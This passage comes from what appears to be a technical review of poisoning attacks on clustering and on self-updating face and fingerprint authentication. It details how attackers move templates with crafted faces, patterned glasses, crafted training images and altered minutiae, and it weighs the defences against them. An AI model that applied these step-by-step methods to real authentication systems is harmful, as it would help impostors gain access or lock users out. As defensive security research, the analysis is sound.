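An adaptive attacker can satisfy these conditions and gains nothing by breaking most of them. The attack points may lie anywhere within the permitted range, including between the clusters. Separation is a property of the genuine data, so the attacker cannot change it by adding points, though real malware families may not be well separated. The defender must enforce the limit on distance, because without it a single outlier can ruin every standard method the paper studies. Malheur already enforces this limit, since its scaling keeps all distances at or below √2.

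The guarantee is useful only when the attacker adds few points. Distances between clusters exceed αs and no distance exceeds 1, so αs must be below 1, which makes the part of the bound that contains r more than 32r. Once the attacker adds about 3% as many points as there are genuine samples, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing, however well separated the clusters are. The attack on Malheur added up to 5%.

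Even with no attack points, the last term is 2/k for k equal clusters, or 20% for ten. Randomly reshuffling all the samples into ten new equal clusters would change only about 18% of the pairs, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a reshuffle. It can rule out merging everything into one cluster, which changes about 90% of the pairs. With α = 10 and s = 0.09, for example, the bound is 32% when r is 0.1% and 68% when r is 1%.

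Linkage algorithms that stop at a fixed number of clusters have no such protection. Ackerman and colleagues prove this for single, complete and average linkage, so averaging distances is not enough by itself. K-means also lacks this protection if its search starts from points chosen to be far apart, because the attacker's outliers then become starting points. Malheur selects its prototypes in a similar way.

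Random starting points are safer, but for ten equal clusters and 95% confidence, the theorem requires e¹⁰ × ln 40 runs, or about 81,000. Fewer may be enough in practice.

A third approach is to add a noise cluster to hold bad points. *Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise* (Ben-David and Haghtalab, 2014) proposes a way to do this for any centre-based algorithm. The guarantees depend on two conditions, which Haghtalab calls niceness of the clean data and mildness of the noise in the thesis *Clustering in the Presence of Noise* (2013). Haghtalab also proves there that simpler ways of making the algorithms robust do not achieve the same guarantees.

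A noise cluster can resist mild contamination but fail when an attacker adds more points. Suppose it lies at a fixed distance of 3 from every point, so that a point far from all centres adds only 9, the squared distance, to the objective. With {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and one or two points at 26, the best two centres are still 1 and 11, and the distant points go to the noise cluster. With three points at 26, as many as in each real cluster, moving a centre from 11 to 26 and treating {10, 11, 12} as noise lowers the objective from 31 to 29.

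Later work relaxed the condition but did not remove this problem. In *Finding Meaningful Cluster Structure Amidst Background Noise*, Kushagra, Samadi and Ben-David require only that the noise contains no significantly large clusters, and contrast this with settings where an adversary places the noise. Background noise may well satisfy this condition, but an attacker who can upload many variants of one program can break it whenever doing so helps the attack. The McAfee case shows that such variants are easy to produce.

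According to *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016), no algorithm can be fully robust to small changes in existing data without violating more basic requirements of clustering. The paper also argues that this sensitivity is unavoidable only on data without a clear cluster structure, and that different algorithms need different structures to be robust. A clear structure does not protect against a bridge, which can join two clear clusters without altering any existing sample.

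### Defences tested against attacks

A defence may withstand an attack designed for another system but fail against an attacker who takes the defence into account. Repeated k-means failed against the attack by Cinà and colleagues, in which the attacker could see the defended system's output. Crussell and Kegelmeyer tried to detect chains of apps, but did not establish how an attacker would redesign the chains to avoid detection.

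In *Robust Fair Clustering* (2022), Chhabra, Li and colleagues tested a consensus-based defence against a different kind of attack. Fair clustering tries to give every cluster about the same mix of protected groups, such as age groups, as the whole data set. The attacker changes the recorded group of some samples, without adding points or changing features, so that the algorithm produces unfair clusters for everyone else.

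The fairness measure is Balance, the lowest value of a ratio computed for each group in each cluster. The ratio is the group's share of the cluster divided by its share of the data, or the inverse if that is smaller. If a group makes up half the data but a quarter of some cluster, Balance is at most 0.5. If a cluster has no members of some group, Balance is 0.

The defence Consensus Fair Clustering (CFC) works in two stages. It first runs k-means on 100 random selections of samples or features and counts how often each pair of samples lands in the same cluster. A neural network then learns new features from these counts, with a penalty for unfair clusters, and CFC derives the final clusters from these features.

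The attacker in the main test could change 15% of the group labels. An optimised attack searched for the most harmful changes, and a second attack assigned the labels at random. The table gives average Balance over repeated runs, with SFD, an existing fair algorithm, for comparison.

| Data | CFC, no attack | CFC, optimised attack | CFC, random labels | SFD, no attack | SFD, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
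| Office objects | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Digits from two collections | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Digits, half with inverted colours | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Faces | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under attack, CFC kept its Balance on the office objects but lost 16% of it on the digits from two collections and 73% on the faces. Its Balance rose on the digits with inverted colours, but those results varied a lot between runs. SFD did worse on every data set after the attack.

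The results provide less evidence about how CFC performs against an attacker who adapts to it. On three of the four data sets, random labels left CFC with a lower Balance than the optimised attack did. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but an attack successfully optimised against CFC should clearly do more damage than random changes. It did so only on the faces, where the defence was also least effective. The test is therefore closer to one against an attack designed without knowledge of the defence.

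CFC is also less accurate than SFD on clean data. On the office objects, it assigned 51% of the samples to the right category, compared with 69% for SFD. On the digits from two collections, the figures were 39% and 43%. Chhabra and colleagues describe CFC as better than the other algorithms in both fairness and clustering quality, but these figures do not support that claim.

They give two reasons why the first stage should resist attack, but neither applies to attacks that add points. The first is that the counts of shared clusters looked almost the same before and after the attack. But the attack changed group labels, which k-means does not use, so it could not have affected the counts. The second is that poisoned samples are rare and so seldom end up in a random selection. On average, though, a random selection contains the same share of poisoned samples as the full data.

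Random selection could still help against a lone bridge point, because a random half of the data omits it half the time. Li and colleagues describe an existing method that repeats a clustering and keeps only core clusters, whose members are grouped together in at least a set share of the runs. If that share is 95% and each run uses a random half of the data, one bridge point cannot join two core clusters. Five points that can each bridge the gap alone can still join them, because at least one is present in about 97% of the runs. Random selection would also omit genuine samples, so it might split a real family connected only by a thin chain.

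## How a self-updating face template can be moved towards an attacker

A face template built as a mean, like a k-means centre, moves only a little when one sample changes. This limited the damage from a single altered sample in clustering, but it protects a self-updating template less, because an attacker can log in repeatedly and each small shift starts where the last one ended. Biggio and colleagues described this attack in 2012 and calculated how many fake faces it takes. To their knowledge, they were the first to point out this weakness in adaptive biometric systems.

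### The update rule

In Biggio and colleagues' system, as described earlier, the template x_c is the mean of n enrolment images, and a new image x gets the score s = 1 / (1 + ‖x − x_c‖). If the score reaches the update threshold θ, the system changes the template to

x_c′ = x_c + (x − x_c) / n.

The template therefore moves 1/n of the way towards the new image. With n = 10, an image at a distance of 1 moves it by 0.1.

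In a finite-window update, n stays fixed, so each new image has the same weight. In an infinite-window update, n grows by one before each update. With ten enrolment images, the first new image has a weight of 1/11 and the second 1/12, so the template is always the plain mean of all the images that have contributed to it.

The score reaches θ when the image is close enough to the template, which means within a distance of

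d = 1/θ − 1.

A threshold of 0.5, for example, gives d = 1. Only images inside a sphere of radius d around the template can change it, and the sphere moves with the template.

### Placing the fake faces

The attacker has perfect knowledge of the system and wants to move the template to x_a, the centroid of their own face images. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Find the point that lies at distance d from the current template, in the direction of x_a.
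2. Print a face with this feature vector and show it to the camera while claiming the victim's identity.
3. Calculate where the template is after the update, and start again from there.

No other placement moves the template towards x_a faster. The template shifts by (x − x_c)/n, and only the part of that shift pointing towards x_a helps the attacker. The sphere limits the length of x − x_c to d, so the best choice is to place x at distance d from x_c, in the direction of x_a.

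Suppose the template is at 0 on a line, the attacker's face is at 2, d is 1 and n is 10. The first fake face is at 1 and moves the template to 0.1. The second is at 1.1 and moves it to 0.2, and so on.

These faces are easy to make with PCA features. PCA is linear, so if the attacker mixes two images pixel by pixel, their feature vectors mix in the same proportions. In the example, the first fake face is half victim and half attacker, and the sixth is one quarter victim and three quarters attacker. The eleventh is the attacker's own average face, and the later ones lie beyond it, exaggerating the differences between the two people.

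The attacker needs the caricatures only to move the template all the way to 2. After ten fake faces the template is at 1, so the attacker's average face is close enough to trigger an update without any print. Ten more logins with a face exactly at 2 would shrink the remaining distance from 1 to about 0.35.

Each printed fake face that updates the template also logs the attacker in, because the update threshold is stricter than the acceptance threshold. The attacker therefore has access from the first print, and poisoning eventually lets them log in without one. It may also lock out the victim. A limit on failed logins would not stop the attack, since none of these logins fails.

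### How many samples the attack takes

Let D be the distance from the victim's template to x_a. Under the finite window, each fake face moves the template by d/n, so the attack takes

nD / d

samples. Under the infinite window the steps get shorter. After i samples the template has moved by

d × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)].

The sum in brackets is never more than ln(1 + i/n). To cover the distance D, the attacker therefore needs at least

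n (exp(D/d) − 1)

samples. With n = 10, D = 2 and d = 1, the finite window takes 20 samples and the infinite window at least 64. Adding up the actual steps gives 68. The table shows how the two rules diverge for n = 10.

| D/d | Finite window | Infinite window, lower bound | Infinite window, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 35 | 37 |
| 2 | 20 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 | 30 | 191 | 201 |

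The 2012 paper prints θ in both formulas where the derivation needs d, which must be a slip. In the example θ is 0.5, so the printed formulas would give 40 and 536 samples instead of 20 and 64. They would also imply that the attack requires fewer samples when the defender chooses a stricter threshold, even though a stricter threshold shortens every step.

Under the infinite window, the number of samples an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the template must move, which protects the template mainly against the last part of the attack. After five samples, the finite-window template has moved by 0.5 and the infinite-window template by 0.39. After ten, they have moved by 1.0 and 0.67. An attacker who needs to move the template only part of the way is therefore not much worse off under the infinite window.

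### Earlier work on anomaly detection

Biggio and colleagues took these results from research on anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs. A simple detector stores the mean of its normal samples and flags anything farther away than a radius r. If it keeps learning from the samples it accepts, an attacker can move the mean until the detector accepts an attack as normal. The radius r corresponds to d for faces, but the detector has only one threshold, so every sample it accepts also changes what it has learnt.

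Nelson and Joseph analysed the infinite window in 2006 and found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the mean has to move. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, called this result surprisingly optimistic. They considered the infinite window unrealistic because a detector that weights all old samples equally cannot keep up with legitimate changes in the data. They proved that under a finite window of n samples, i attack samples move the mean by exactly i/n radii.

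That proof covers the rule used for the face templates, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out because the system in effect discards a copy of the current mean. A detector that stores individual samples has to choose which one to discard. If it chooses at random, the attacker progresses at the same speed on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored sample closest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In a simulation with 100 initial samples and 500 attack samples, the mean still moved at a roughly constant speed. With few features it moved about as far as under the infinite window, and with 100 features it moved almost as fast as under average-out.

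Their longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), also lists a rule that discards the oldest sample, as the name "window" suggests. This rule is better for an attacker than average-out. At first, fake samples replace the original ones, which lie farther back than the current mean, so adding the new sample and removing the old one both move the mean forward. In the example with D = 2 and d = 1, if all ten enrolment images lie at 0, the template passes 2 after 13 samples instead of 20. In the long run, each sample moves it by 2d/(n + 1), nearly twice as far as under average-out. The choice of rule also matters for faces, because the system that Roli and colleagues describe averages the latest n images that passed the update threshold.

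Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests to a research institute, using 20 kinds of real exploit. They pieced together attack requests from parts of normal ones, so that each came close to the ideal point. The mean moved at a steady speed, but about half as fast as the theory predicts, because the requests only approximated the ideal points. The attacks still succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the original samples.

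These exploits lay at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and over such a short distance even the infinite window offers little protection. By the formulas above, it raises the number of samples an attacker needs from 0.18n to about 0.20n. An attacker usually has to move a face template farther than this.

### The 2012 experiment

Biggio and colleagues had 60 images of each of 40 people. For each person, they randomly chose ten images to calculate the PCA features and the templates and ten more to set the thresholds, and kept the other 40 for testing. They then simulated an attack by every person on every other, 1,560 pairs in all, with n = 10.

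For one of these pairs, the paper reports the attack step by step. Under the finite window, the template reached the attacker's centroid after 20 samples, so D was about twice d, as in the example above. The attacker's false acceptance rate (FAR) reached 40% after 10 samples.

Across all pairs, most attacks under the finite window took 10 to 20 samples. Biggio and colleagues doubted that an attacker could often make more than ten attempts without getting caught, so they looked closely at the results after five and ten.

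| Samples | Attacker's FAR | Victim's GAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1% for most victims | Below 50% for several victims |
| 5 | 10–20% | Almost unchanged |
| 10 | Near 50% for most victims | Much lower for most victims |

The result after five samples is probably the most worrying, because the attacker can now log in with a bare face about once in every five to ten attempts, while the victim has no more trouble than before. After ten samples, the system is more likely to accept the attacker than the victim, although most of the attacks are still incomplete. These rates are averages over 39 attackers for each victim, so an attacker who resembles the victim would presumably do better.

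The formula nD/d helps to explain why so few samples are enough. If most attacks took 10 to 20 samples with n = 10, most attackers were between one and two update distances from the victim. This fits fairly well with an update threshold at 0% FAR, which puts the edge of the sphere near the closest validation image of another person. Typical faces of other people were apparently not much farther away. Five samples move the template by half of d, which is a quarter to a half of the distance to most attackers.

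Under the infinite window, the attacks needed far more samples to finish and the FAR rose more slowly, though it still rose significantly after a few samples. This agrees with the calculation above, in which ten samples under the infinite window move the template about as far as seven under the finite one.

The researchers repeated the experiment with templates made from five images instead of ten. As both formulas predict, the attacks took half as many samples and had almost the same effect on FAR and GAR.

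### From simulation to a real camera

Several users had a low GAR before any attack, which suggests that their images varied a lot compared with the differences between people. Better features would let the defender use a smaller d. For example, if a user's images all lay within a quarter of the distance D to the attacker, the defender could set d to D/4 without losing genuine updates, and a finite-window attack with n = 10 would take 40 samples.

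Most templates in the 2012 system never changed in normal operation, so the defender could have prevented the attack by switching off self-update and lost almost nothing. The experiment shows how quickly an attacker can exploit the update rule, but not what users would lose without it.

The simulation also assumed that the victim never logged in between the fake faces. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that others could study a mixture of genuine and fake samples in the same way. In their system, genuine logins would probably have made little difference, since they rarely triggered an update even before the attack. In a system that adapts well, genuine logins would pull the template back. With n = 10, one genuine image at the original position undoes a tenth of the displacement so far. Kloft and Laskov proved that the average displacement has an upper limit if the attacker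 supplies only a fixed share of the samples.

A more serious question is whether printed faces would work. Biggio and colleagues calculated the attack samples and their effect on the template, but report no test with prints in front of a camera. They rely on earlier studies in which printed photographs fooled face-recognition systems, but those photographs only had to pass as the victim. A poisoning sample has to pass the stricter update threshold, and the ideal sample lies exactly on that threshold.

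Suppose paper, ink and lighting shift the feature vector by a distance e, at right angles to the line between the two faces. To keep the sample within the sphere, the attacker can then aim for a distance of at most √(d² − e²) along that line, instead of d. If e is 0.6d, each step is 20% shorter, and the attack takes about 25 samples instead of 20. If e is larger than d, no sample triggers an update.

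An error that large is quite possible in this system. For most users, none of the normal test images came within d of the template, even though they showed the real person and were taken with the same webcam as the enrolment images. A print would have to match the template more closely than the user's live face did. It might, because a print of an average face has no changing expression and the attacker can control the light, but this would have to be tested with actual prints.

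### Other scores, less knowledge and several templates

The 2012 attack assumed one PCA template per user and an attacker with perfect knowledge. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) dropped these assumptions and reported that the attack also succeeds against users with several templates, against different matchers (the methods that score how alike two faces are), and in more realistic scenarios.

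Changing the score need not change the attack. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, uses exp(−‖x − x_c‖²) instead of 1 / (1 + ‖x − x_c‖). The system then updates the template with any image within a distance of

d = √(ln(1/θ)).

At a threshold of 0.5, d is about 0.83 instead of 1. The attacker can put this value into the same formulas, and the same works for any other score that depends only on the distance and falls as the distance grows. In Russu's example, with n = 5, an attacker with perfect knowledge replaced the template after nine fake faces.

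A matcher that does not compare vectors in this way is harder to attack, because the attacker may have no straight line to follow or no simple way to turn a point back into a face. Russu expects that well-designed heuristics can solve the problem of recovering a face.

Roli and colleagues tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who lacks the victim's template but has a photograph similar enough to trigger an update. For one attacker and victim, with n = 5, the attack took 14 fake faces, more than with perfect knowledge. With either level of knowledge, the system was already quite likely to accept the attacker's bare face after half of the samples, and the victim's GAR fell quickly. Russu likewise found that an attacker with limited knowledge needed more samples but achieved similar results.

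Not knowing the exact template hinders the attacker little, partly because the error in their estimate soon becomes negligible. The attacker can treat the photograph as the template and calculate how each fake face would move it. Since the real template moves towards the same fake faces, the error is multiplied by 1 − 1/n with each update. With n = 5, about a tenth of it is left after ten updates.

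Suppose D is 2, d is 1 and n is 5, so the attack takes ten samples with perfect knowledge. Now suppose the attacker's photograph is 0.6 away from the template, at right angles to the line. An attacker who knows the size of this error and always takes the longest step it allows needs 11 samples. In practice, the attacker would probably not know the size and would have to take shorter steps to be safe.

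The attacker may also be unable to tell whether the template has been updated. A successful login shows only that the fake face reached the acceptance threshold. If it didn't reach the update threshold, the template stays the same but the attacker's estimate of it changes. The next sample would then also be too far from the real template to update it, and the attacker could keep logging in without moving the template.

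Finding a first photograph that triggers an update could be the hardest part of the attack. In the 2012 system, most users' own webcam images were not similar enough to trigger one, so a picture from a social network, taken with another camera in different light, would be unlikely to work. An attacker is more likely to find a suitable photograph if the system updates often, so a template that adapts well would be easier for a stranger to start poisoning.

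Several photographs of the user would help an attacker. In a separate example, Russu considers an attacker who has three and knows how the system calculates its score. The system accepts or rejects a face by its average similarity to the user's stored images, and the photographs score between 0.46 and 0.56. The attacker computes the face with the highest average similarity to the three photographs. This face scores 0.63, although the attacker has never seen the stored images. Russu uses this face to get past the acceptance threshold, but it could also be the starting point for poisoning.

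Russu points out that when a system stores several templates per user, an attacker who wants to impersonate the victim can replace or add one template, whereas one who wants to lock the victim out has to spoil most of them. The effect of either attack then depends largely on how the system combines the scores from the templates.

Suppose a victim has five templates and the acceptance threshold is 0.6. Everyone scores 0.8 against their own templates and 0.3 against other people's. The attacker replaces some of the victim's templates with templates of the attacker's face.

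| Templates replaced | Attacker, best score | Victim, best score | Attacker, average score | Victim, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the system uses the best score, replacing one template is enough to let the attacker in, and the victim notices nothing. If it uses the average, the attacker has to replace three templates. By then the system rejects the victim, who may complain, which makes the attack easier to discover.

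Citing the 2013 paper on face templates, Roli and colleagues mention that multiple templates can reduce the fall in the victim's GAR. They present this fall as a side effect of the attack. But an attacker who only wants access benefits from keeping the victim's GAR high, because a user who can still log in has little reason to suspect anything.

### Adaptation against security

Biggio and colleagues concluded from the 2012 experiment that faster-adapting update rules can be easier to poison. The finite-window rule keeps up better with a changing face, but it also lets an attacker move the template with fewer samples. They called for more research on this trade-off in other systems and with other update rules.

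The update formulas allow a rough comparison between genuine updates and an attack. Suppose a user grows a beard, which permanently shifts their face in feature space by less than d, so the new images still trigger updates. The middle column below shows how many genuine updates the template needs to cover half the shift. The last column shows how many fake faces an attacker needs if D is twice d.

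| Update rule | Genuine updates to cover half the change | Fake faces to replace the template |
|---|---|---|
| Finite window, n = 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Finite window, n = 100 | 69 | 200 |
| Infinite window, after 10 images | 10 | 68 |
| Infinite window, after 100 images | 100 | 643 |

Increasing n in the finite window slows both the attack and the template's adaptation to the user by the same factor. The infinite window offers a better trade-off at this distance. After ten images, it needs slightly more genuine updates than a finite window with n = 10, but an attacker needs more than three times as many fake faces. However, the infinite window adapts more slowly as images accumulate. After 1,000 images, the template needs another 1,000 updates to cover half of the change, so after a year of many logins a day, it barely adapts.

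The defender can also make the update threshold stricter by reducing d. Halving d doubles the number of samples the attacker needs under the finite window. Under the infinite window, with n = 10 and D twice the original d, it raises the minimum from 64 samples to 536. But a smaller d also excludes more of the user's own images from updates, and most templates in the 2012 system already never changed. If a beard changes the user's face by more than d, most of the new images no longer trigger updates, and the template continues to represent the old face whatever the value of n.

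Face recognition has improved, but there is still reason to update templates. In a doctoral thesis, Giulia Orru observes that deep learning features describe faces compactly and well, but recognition still suffers from ageing, expression, pose and changes in lighting. Adaptive methods address this at the risk of letting impostors in among the templates. The trade-off therefore persists in systems newer than the PCA ones in which Biggio and colleagues first measured it. In 2019, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic described another poisoning attack, in *Biometric Backdoors*, on systems that update templates without supervision.

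## Later attacks on face and fingerprint templates and enrolment data

Two parts of the 2012 attack do not carry over to modern face recognition. Mixing photographs no longer gives the attacker a face with a chosen feature vector, because deep neural networks, unlike PCA, are not linear. A system that checks for a live person may also reject printed faces. Lovisotto and colleagues add that an attacker whose prints passed such a check would have little reason to use poisoning, since they could log in with a print at any time. Their attacker therefore appears before the camera in person, wearing glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame.

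### Finding the steps between two faces

The attacker has one photograph of the victim, perhaps from social media, and up to 50 photographs of themselves facing the camera. In the main version of the attack, they know the network and the update rule but not the images in the victim's template. A program draws glasses onto the attacker's photographs and adjusts the colours of the frame to minimise

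‖f(x with glasses) − f(y)‖,

where f is the network's feature vector, x is a photograph of the attacker and y is the photograph of the victim.

For the glasses to work when printed and worn, the program can change only the frame, which covers about 8.6% of the image, and it avoids colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Because pose and expression will vary at the camera, it fits one pair of glasses to all the attacker's photographs at once and favours patterns that work about equally well in all of them.

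Running this search in two stages produces the intermediate samples. The program starts with a random pattern and adjusts it until the glasses have almost no effect, so that the network still places the wearer where it would place the attacker's bare face. It then changes the pattern in small steps so that the network places the wearer closer to the victim, and keeps each version as an intermediate sample.

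The attacker still has to choose which pair to wear. Unlike the attacker with perfect knowledge in 2012, they cannot calculate exactly which images the system will accept. The system may reject them in an early pair, while a late pair hardly moves the template. Rejections are a problem because Face ID, for instance, asks for the passcode after five failed attempts.

To estimate the edge, the attacker rehearses on other people whose photographs are public. The attacker builds a template for each of them and measures how many steps it takes before the system accepts the glasses, and how far the result then lies from a known photograph. Lovisotto and colleagues expected these figures to apply to the victim too, because networks learn to separate people by similar distances. Ten rehearsals were enough in their experiments. The systems accepted about 80% of the samples chosen this way, and after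 a rejection the attacker moved on to a later pair.

Better recognition makes it easier for the attacker to find a first photograph of the victim that triggers an update. Finding one may have been the hardest part of attacking the 2012 system. Lovisotto and colleagues use the same threshold for acceptance and updating, which they describe as general practice in current products. At that threshold, their systems wrongly rejected about 1% to 3% of genuine images, so almost any ordinary photograph of the victim would trigger an update.

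### How often the glasses worked

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on 500 people from the VGGFace2 dataset. They used 100 people to set the thresholds, divided the rest into attackers and victims, and simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. Each template began with ten images, and the system permanently added every image it accepted, an update policy called infinite window.

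To compare a new image with the template, each system measured its distance from the mean of the stored images or from the closest stored image, or used a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary from the user's images alone. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. The table gives the share of attacks that had succeeded after one, three and ten attempts, including rejected attempts.

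| Network | Distance from the mean | Distance from the closest image | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1% / 9% / 77% | 40% / 93% / 95% | 6% / 35% / 81% |
| VGG16 | 4% / 19% / 85% | 61% / 98% / 100% | 9% / 42% / 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% / 20% / 97% | 38% / 95% / 96% | 9% / 54% / 87% |

The 2012 result therefore still holds with modern features, at least in simulation and when the attacker knows the network. A rough calculation shows why FaceNet's much better features do not lengthen the attack. FaceNet scales every feature vector to length 1. With 512 features, the vectors of two unrelated faces should be nearly at right angles, and so about √2 (1.41) apart. The acceptance distance from the mean was 0.96, so a typical attacker starts about 1.5 acceptance distances from the victim. Most attackers in 2012 were also between one and two update distances away.

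The system starts to accept the attacker's bare face once the mean has moved by about 0.45. The infinite-window formula gives seven samples for this shift with ten enrolment images, which fits the jump from 9% to 77% between three and ten attempts. FaceNet separates people well, but its vectors have length 1 and so cannot be very far apart. A threshold loose enough to accept nearly every genuine image covers most of that distance.

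An attacker can poison a system much faster if it matches against the closest stored image instead of a mean. As in single-linkage clustering, one accepted sample partway between the attacker and the victim acts as a bridge, because the attacker's bare face only has to be close to that sample. With a mean, the ten genuine images limit how far each new sample moves the template.

Giving more weight to recent images also helped the attacker when the system used the mean. The success rate after three attempts rose from 9–20% to 55–86%. The same trade-off appeared in the 2012 experiment.

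Victims would notice little, because the systems rejected them about as often as before. The original ten images stayed in the template, so victims could still match them. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Biggio and colleagues, which used templates of five images with a finite window. In those experiments, the system rejected the victim more than 40% of the time after five fake faces and more than 90% after ten. If a system uses the closest stored image and weights all images equally, an added image cannot cause a rejection, because it only gives the victim one more chance to match.

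### What happens when the attacker knows less

The attack is much weaker if the attacker has to design the glasses on a different network from the one under attack. Across all the combinations Lovisotto and colleagues tested, the average success rate after ten attempts fell from about 90% to about 14%. Even between two versions of FaceNet trained on different photographs, the attack succeeded in only 22% to 27% of cases in one direction and 9% to 14% in the other. Most failures happened because the system never accepted any of the glasses.

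The 14% may still be too high for a real outsider. In these tests, the attacker designed the glasses on a substitute network but rehearsed the attack on the real one. Someone who buys the same model of phone could perhaps rehearse this way, though with many more failed logins than the simulation counts.

Lovisotto and colleagues also added the glasses digitally to existing photographs instead of having people wear them. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with real printed glasses, but Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning needs finer control, because each sample's exact distance from the template matters. The attacker would also have to make a new pair for each step. A system such as Face ID, which also uses depth images, might be harder to mislead with a printed pattern.

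Other research has made it less safe to assume that a template stays secret. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered templates using only the system's decisions to accept or reject each attempt. This worked regardless of how the system protected its templates, as long as recognition stayed accurate. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reports using a face-generating model to cut the number of attempts by more than 80%.

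A recovered template would give an attacker the knowledge that the 2012 experiment assumed. But the attack by Rahimi and colleagues involves feeding a large number of artificial templates into the system, which a limit on failed logins should prevent. Their attack also makes poisoning less necessary, because the system accepted faces rebuilt from the recovered templates more than 98% of the time.

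### One crafted image in a classifier's training data

Some systems train a classifier on the user's enrolled images and retrain it when new ones arrive. *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) attacked an SVM that used FaceNet features. Adding a single crafted image to its training data caused an authentication error of more than 50% in the most successful attacks.

Garofalo's master's thesis, *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (2018), gives the steps and error rates for an attack on a closely related system. The system uses OpenFace, an open-source tool that describes a face by 128 features. The attacker knows all the training images and settings and trains an identical copy of the classifier. They start with an existing image, typically of somebody else but labelled as the user, and shift its feature vector slightly in the direction that most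 increases the classifier's errors. They then retrain the copy and repeat both steps until the errors no longer grow.

This gives the attacker a list of numbers, which they must turn into a picture. Garofalo's program takes a face photograph and adds small random changes to one square patch at a time. It keeps a change if the network's features for the picture move closer to the target. As the program runs, the patches get smaller and the changes get stronger. In a simpler test, with a classifier that told only two people apart, the finished picture did as much damage as the ideal vector.

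For the one-class SVM, Garofalo used photographs of 46 celebrities and varied the number of training images and ν, the maximum share of them that may fall outside the boundary. The table lists the product of the two, which is the most images the classifier could leave out.

| ν | Training images | Images it may leave out | Error before | Error after one crafted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | 3.3% | 40.1% |
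| 0.05 | 90 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 6 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 90 | 18 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The damage falls steadily as the classifier is allowed to leave out more training images. A plausible reason is that a classifier that may leave out only one or two images has to stretch its boundary to include the crafted one, while a classifier that may leave out more can exclude it. This works much like trimming in k-means and has a similar drawback. At ν = 0.2 with 30 images, the unpoisoned classifier accepted only about 0.15% of strangers' images, so nearly all of its 3.5% error came from rejecting the real user.

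The attack mainly makes the classifier accept strangers. With ν at 0.05 and 30 training images, the share of strangers' images that the classifier accepted rose from 0.7% to 43.6%. The attacker had tuned the attack against nine strangers, and the test images apparently showed the same nine, so the experiment doesn't establish how often the classifier would accept somebody new.

Garofalo assumes that the system accepts the crafted image and retrains on it. A self-updating system would first compare the image with the current template, and might well reject a stranger's face with a wrong label. The attack is therefore more relevant to enrolment, or to a system that accepts training images without such a check.

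### Ordinary photographs at enrolment

The system cannot check enrolment images against a template because none exists yet. Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, describe an attacker who intercepts photographs as a user signs up for a web service, for example through a vulnerable home router, and adds some of their own. These are ordinary photographs, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the server.

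In tests with FaceNet, four or five photographs of the attacker mixed with four or five of the user were enough to make the system accept both people, and its overall accuracy did not fall. This is less surprising than Garofalo's result, because about half the training data showed the attacker, compared with about 3% when one crafted image is added to 30 genuine ones. A classifier trained to treat two faces as the same person will accept both, so the difficult part of the attack is intercepting the enrolment.

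An insider could poison a face-recognition system without intercepting anything. The University of Maryland's *What are poisoning attacks?* gives the hypothetical example of a company that asks employees for photographs to use in its system. An employee submits a poisoned photograph and gains hidden control over the system.

### Locking a finger out

Poisoning can also aim only to make a system reject the real user. *LOPA* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) attacks fingerprint systems that update their own templates. Such a system may store a fingerprint as a table of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The attacker makes small linear changes to the victim's table to produce a series of slightly altered fingerprints. The system accepts them and updates the template, which gradually drifts away from the real finger.

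As a simplified example, suppose a matcher pairs two minutiae if they are within 10 pixels of each other, and the system replaces the template after each accepted login. An attacker who shifts the minutiae by 8 pixels in the same direction at each login stays within the limit. After two logins, the template's minutiae are 16 pixels from those of the real finger, which no longer matches. Real matchers usually align two prints before comparing them, so a uniform shift would not be enough, but small distortions could accumulate in the same way.

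Xue and colleagues report that the average genuine acceptance rate (GAR) of the targeted fingers dropped by 42.86%, and that the average matching score and average number of matched minutiae also fell. If the system had accepted 95% of genuine attempts before the attack, it would accept 52% afterwards if the drop is in percentage points, or 54% if it is relative. In both cases, it would reject the finger's owner nearly half the time.

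This attack is easier to notice than the one with coloured glasses, and the user can end it by enrolling again. It starts from the victim's template, so the attacker needs that template or a good copy of the fingerprint. On a real scanner, the attacker would also have to make an artificial finger for each altered print or find a way to submit the data directly.

### Backdoors in the recognition network

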